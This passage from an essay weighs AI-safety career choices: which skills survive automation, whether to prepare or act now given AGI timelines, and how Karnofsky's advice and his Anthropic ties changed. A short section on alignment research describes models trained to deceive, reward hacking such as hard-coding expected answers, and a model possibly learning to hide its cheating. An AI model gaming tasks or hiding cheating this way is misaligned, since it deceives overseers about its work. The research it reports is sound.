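Automation is another reason to choose carefully which skills to build. Todd (2025) argued in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* that AI lowers the value of skills it can replace but raises the value of those it can't, because the remaining tasks limit how much gets done. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average American bank branch from 21 to 13. They also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for two decades. It fell only after online banking automated much more of the work.

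Simple arithmetic shows why the last few tasks matter so much. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of a job at almost no cost, and the worker spends the time saved on the rest. Their output can then rise by a factor of up to 1/(1 − *s*). That limit is 1.5 if AI does a third of the job, 10 at 90%, and 100 at 99%. At 100%, the employer doesn't need the worker. Todd describes a similar pattern in a model by the research group Epoch AI. In the model, wages rise about tenfold and then plunge in the late 2030s if AI automates everything, but they keep rising if people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks.

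Todd looks for skills with four features:

- AI finds them hard to learn.
- They become more useful as people use more AI.
- They produce something people would buy much more of if it were cheaper.
- Few other people can learn them quickly.

Todd's list includes leadership, communication, getting things done in government, and using AI to solve real problems. The first three closely match aptitudes on Karnofsky's list. Todd expects leadership to be automated later because success in running an organisation takes years to judge, which makes it hard to train AI by trial and error. He also warned that AI might surpass most people at such work fairly soon.

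Software engineering, another of Karnofsky's aptitudes, is a harder case. Code is much easier to check, so AI has improved at it quickly. In June 2025 Todd wrote that AI could manage coding tasks of only about an hour, but by May 2026 he described it as very good at tasks of several hours.

Todd noted in 2025 that besides writing code, an engineer's job involves coordinating with a team and understanding a huge code base. He told Qureshi that engineers who review AI-generated code are busier and more valuable than ever. Whether companies will hire more of them depends on demand for software. If engineers become three times as productive, a company needs as many as before only if it wants three times as much software.

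Beginners have worse prospects than experienced engineers. The previous edition of 80,000 Hours' guide recommended programming bootcamps that could take someone from no experience to a job in six to 12 months. The current edition still lists bootcamps as an option, but warns that standard junior office jobs seem among the easiest to replace with AI. If companies hire fewer juniors, fewer people will get the practice that teaches them to spot bad code.

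Karnofsky's test for this aptitude is whether someone gets raises and promotions in an ordinary software job. For beginners, the test should therefore also include whether they are learning to choose what to build, direct AI systems and catch the AI's mistakes. The project manager at the hospital-software company may be better placed than a new programmer to learn the first two, and can start by using AI for part of their present job.

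## Whether to keep preparing or act now

Anyone who builds a skill for later risks never getting to use it. Linch, the commenter who questioned whether long specialisation suits crunch time, expected that period to reward competent people who would drop everything to work on hard problems outside their specialty.

Linch took their evidence from the early years of cryptocurrency trading and from the pandemic. Much of the success in crypto, they said, went to talented people who saw a rare opportunity and changed their lives to seize it. During the pandemic, Youyang Gu built his own models of the disease, and the software writer Patrick McKenzie worked on VaccinateCA, which helped Californians find vaccines. Linch thought such outsiders had mostly done better than established experts doing similar work, though not in developing mRNA vaccines or in much of the testing and sequencing. They also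 had the impression, from outside the field, that fairly junior people did a lot of the most important work in AI safety.

Karnofsky replied that people willing to drop everything would find better opportunities if they had also built an aptitude, and that some openings would exist only for people with years behind them. He named five groups:

- senior people in AI labs and government
- people who know how to run large projects or organisations
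- people with large audiences or networks
- people who have worked with large AI models for many years
- people who have spent years studying the main risks

Karnofsky agreed that newcomers can succeed quickly when a problem is new and few people work on it, as in AI safety research in 2021. He thought jumping into such a field could be an excellent move because people get big responsibilities early, but he wasn't sure that the most important problems would reliably be of this kind. Linch conceded that excellence matters and partly carries over to other fields, since many of the successful crypto traders had already been great programmers or financial traders.

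They still disagreed about how to get ready. Linch suggested sometimes doing crunch-time work in less important periods, as practice. Karnofsky didn't think people need to practise dropping everything, as long as they avoid becoming too attached to their job and community. Max Daniel, another commenter, was closer to Linch and thought people can get better at spotting an unusual opportunity and acting on it.

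Linch's examples are all successes, and nobody counted the amateurs whose pandemic models were wrong. Anyone with a computer could also start the work in those examples, but a person can't become a senior official just by dropping everything else. Still, Karnofsky's list is a stronger argument for entering AI early than he suggested. People mostly gain seniority at a lab, or years of experience with large models, by working in AI. Someone who joined a lab in 2021 now has five years of both. The project manager at the hospital-software company has neither, and would have to rely on knowing how to run large projects.

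### The odds of being too late

A first-year university student put the choice into numbers. "Acting now" means studying machine learning full-time and trying to contribute to alignment research as soon as possible. "Investing" means staying at university, building foundations and perhaps doing some community building. The student gave each option an impact score for two possible futures:

| | AI comes soon | AI comes later |
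|---|---|---|
| Acting now | 5 | 2 |
| Investing | 0 | 50 |

If the two futures are equally likely, acting now is worth 3.5 and investing is worth 25. If *q* is the chance that AI comes soon, acting now is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) and investing is worth 50(1 − *q*), so investing is better until *q* passes 48/53, or about 91%. The student thought that anyone 91% confident about something this uncertain should worry about being overconfident. They concluded that people should bet on the future in which they have the most leverage, even if it isn't the most likely one.

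The student acknowledged making up the scores, and the answer depends on them. If investing yields 10 instead of 50, the threshold falls to 8/13, or about 62%. Lifland and colleagues' range of 35–65% for full white-collar automation before 2028 includes that figure. Someone who accepts their forecast could therefore justify either choice by adjusting a score that nobody can measure.

Two of the other scores are also doubtful. The student gave acting now only 2 points if AI comes later, reasoning that people would use up their savings without building deep foundations. But people who work in AI safety for several years learn a lot on the job. If acting now scores 8 in that future and investing scores 10, the threshold drops to 29%.

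The score of 0 for investing if AI comes soon assumes that students do nothing useful until they finish. An organiser at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, has met several people who think short timelines obviously rule out a PhD. The organiser thinks they overlook what they could do during the degree. PhD students have flexible hours, often some income, and many people on campus to organise. Raising the score from 0 to 2 moves the 62% threshold back up to 73%.

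### Early work and spreading bets

When someone does the work may also matter. In an online discussion about whether to do a PhD, one person offered a model in which a six-year delay leaves a career with 45% of its value, because AI may arrive first. In that model, the delay is worth it if it makes the person a bit more than twice as effective. A commenter objected that the model assigns the same value to every year of work before AI arrives.

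The commenter guessed that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and might still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived. Early work on building the community has more time to compound. The commenter roughly estimated that a year of this work now could be worth three to ten times as much as a year of it a decade later. Some research steps also have to wait for others, so 100 people can't do in one year what ten people can do in ten. Tripling both scores for acting now in the student's original example lowers the threshold from 91% to 75%.

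The model's author replied with several reasons to keep preparing. People working just before powerful AI arrives will know much better what it looks like. Experienced researchers may become more valuable as the field fills with beginners who need direction. A PhD also mostly replaces a person's most junior working years, which are probably their least productive. And leaving a PhD is easier than starting one, so a student can still change course if their timelines shorten. But the author added that if timelines shorten because the AI has arrived, it is too late to switch, while people who learn that they have longer than they thought can still adjust. This is a reason to behave as if time is short.

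All these effects are plausible, but nobody knows how large they are, so it is risky for a whole community to choose the same plan. The commenter who stressed urgency didn't want that either. In the commenter's view, someone who puts a third of their probability on AI within ten years, a third on a medium wait and a third on a longer one might want the community to split its effort 70%, 15% and 15%, which would still leave almost a third of its people preparing for later.

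### Who should bet on which timeline

80,000 Hours has shifted its own work towards the near term. In April 2025 it announced that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives two main reasons. AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier, and people have a chance to influence it before governments and companies settle on laws and norms.

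The organisation had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so its values hadn't changed, but it now used staff time differently. It would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and it admitted those areas would become more neglected. It called the new strategy a bet that might fail. It still didn't think that everyone who wants the most impact should work on AI.

Until January 2026 the announcement referred to "AGI by 2030", but it now says "within the next decade". 80,000 Hours thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in 2030–2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period a probability above half. Lifland and colleagues moved the other way in the autumn of 2026, towards 2027. A student who rewrote their plans after each of these changes would finish very little. For this reason, a staff member commenting on the organisation's new AI guide recommended against adjusting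 plans month to month, though they thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider their plans. They also wanted many people to keep building leverage into the 2030s, even at the risk of being too late, because they thought this could multiply a person's impact by about ten.

In his May interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He took the earliest scenario seriously. Forecasters he trusted had told him there was about a 10% chance that AI would begin automating AI research that year, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at 60%. But he didn't think everyone should plan for the shortest timeline, because a senior government official and a new graduate have very different leverage.

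The student's method shows why career stage matters. Suppose an official would score 30 by acting now, whether AI comes soon or later. Spending five more years earning promotions would raise the score to 40 if AI comes later, but lower it to 0 if AI comes soon. The official should act now if the chance that AI comes soon is above 25%. The student has little to offer yet and expects to gain a lot by preparing, so could reasonably wait until that chance was far higher.

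But preparation doesn't have to take years if Todd is right that many people can make the move in months. Some employers could use them now. He told Qureshi that METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects and enough staff for one or two a quarter. At that rate it would need four to eight years to finish them, which is longer than several of the forecasts allow.

### How Karnofsky's advice changed

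In 2021 Karnofsky called for vigilance instead of action. By 2023 he could list types of jobs that might help, including alignment research, information security and advising governments, but in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, on Cold Takes, he still advised against rushing into a mediocre fit. He wrote that people should, if necessary, stay out of AI while they built skills and waited for a great fit. Meanwhile they could look at job postings, talk to people in the field, and stay ready to switch.

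He also told readers to "jog, don't sprint". He had seen people conclude that they must work around the clock, and he thought this damaged their health and judgement. Most of the jobs on his list required good judgement because there were no reliable instructions for doing them.

In 2024, Karnofsky wrote in *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* that for someone who wanted to help but had been waiting for the right moment, "this might be it", though he immediately added "Or not!" The jobs were demanding, but they were at established organisations with fairly clear goals, and many were open to people who knew little about AI. He listed the UK AI Safety Institute, fellowships that lead into American policy work, three AI companies and METR, which he advised.

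Many of these jobs involved "evals", tests of whether an AI system can do something dangerous, such as explain how to build a bioweapon. Others involved deciding what a company must do if a system can. Karnofsky thought software engineers were especially valuable and project management was also useful. This was the first time Karnofsky's advice pointed the project manager in the earlier example to particular employers.

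By July 2025 Karnofsky was much blunter. He told 80,000 Hours that it was "insane" not to have tried to find a job in AI safety, though he distinguished this from trying hard and failing. He said the "lamest part" of his 2021 series had been its answer to what people should do. Now he could describe 39 projects, which he had come across without fully surveying the field.

Alignment research has changed the most. Around 2016, researchers mostly theorised, because no AI was capable enough to make experiments very informative. Now they can train a model to deceive people and test ways of catching it. They can also work on reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task without really doing it. For example, a model asked to write an app might hard-code the expected answers.

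One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that such tricks are fine, and tell it the opposite once people start using it. This might keep the model from learning to cheat when told not to. Researchers can check whether it then cheats less, although Karnofsky warned that it might only have become better at hiding the cheating.

This kind of work suits people who want a manager, a defined task and a fair performance review. Karnofsky said that around 2020 funders had most wanted people who could start organisations, but by 2025 he advised most people to join one. They could list organisations, sort them roughly by number of openings, and look for one whose mission and people they liked.

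Karnofsky's remark about insanity applied only to people who want to help and have never looked for a job, and he added that they don't have to take one that doesn't fit. Looking takes a few evenings, but getting hired is harder. Wiblin, who was interviewing him again, pointed out that most people couldn't get a job at Anthropic or a similar organisation at any given moment. Karnofsky agreed, but neither said how many people apply for each job.

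### What stayed the same

Karnofsky still put great weight on personal fit. He said in 2025 that when several jobs seem like they could be the best, people should choose the one where they will thrive, because beyond a certain point their estimates of impact are mostly noise. He was scared of people forcing themselves into jobs they hate because the jobs are important in theory. He thought AI was probably the most important problem to work on, but not by orders of magnitude. He wouldn't tell someone with an incredible opportunity to help farm animals or the global poor to drop it for mediocre AI work they disliked.

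He also remained unsure whether any given piece of work would help. Wiblin asked whether a project's chance of doing more good than harm was more like 60% or 51%. Karnofsky thought it was below 51% over the whole future of humanity, but that 60% was more reasonable over a few decades. For example, alignment research might give people false confidence or help a would-be dictator control an army of AI systems, and even a good safety researcher might do harm by annoying the wrong person.

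This doubt is in tension with Karnofsky's new urgency. In 2021, one of his main reasons for telling people to prepare was that he didn't know which actions would help, and four years later he was still close to 50/50. Feedback on the immediate task has improved, so a researcher can now find out whether a model cheats less, but not whether that makes the next century go better.

Part of his answer was that many people working on many projects are more likely to help overall than any one person is. If 10,000 people each had an independent 51% chance of doing some good and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, their combined effect would be good about 98% of the time. But their chances aren't independent, because people in AI safety read the same arguments and talk to one another, so they may all be wrong in the same direction.

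A better reason for the change is that the new jobs also build skills. Someone who spends two years testing models gains experience that was hard to get outside a few labs in 2021, and they can leave if they come to think the work is harmful. For a person with a good offer, acting now and preparing have become much the same. People without such an offer still face the choice Karnofsky described in 2023.

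### His ties to Anthropic

Readers should be more careful with the parts of this advice that favour AI companies. In both the 2023 and 2024 posts, Karnofsky disclosed his marriage and his wife's financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. By the 2025 interview he had joined Anthropic, and Wiblin put the family's stake in the tens, possibly hundreds, of millions of dollars. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October as a step towards selling shares to the public, still names his wife, Daniela Amodei, as president and co-founder.

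His advice became more favourable to working at these companies as his ties to them grew. In 2023 he called it "a pretty reasonable take" that people in jobs outside safety and security at AI companies might do more harm than good by speeding up dangerous technology. In 2025 he argued for taking ordinary business jobs at a company one thinks is good, though he granted that this was debatable. He also suggested that eight or nine of every ten talented people focused on safety should go to the most responsible company they can think of. He clearly admires Anthropic's record, but he said that other organisations also do amazing work and that not everyone should join Anthropic.

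Karnofsky called the worry about bias "totally legitimate". He said he doesn't care about money but didn't expect people to believe him, and that listeners shouldn't simply trust anyone who works at an AI company. His ties to the industry don't show that he is wrong, since the growth in safety jobs could have changed his mind anyway. His advice to look for work is sound because people can follow it without joining an AI company, and he suggested that they lean towards nonprofits when they draw up their lists.

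The case for joining Anthropic depends much more on trusting its leaders. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a February 2026 post about Anthropic's new safety rules, Karnofsky expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". GovAI reported that the company argued it would fall behind less responsible rivals if it slowed down to put protections in place and they didn't. Anyone who had joined expecting Anthropic to stop in that situation would have had to reconsider. People weighing an offer there should ask what they would do if the company changed its rules again, and whether they have saved enough to leave.
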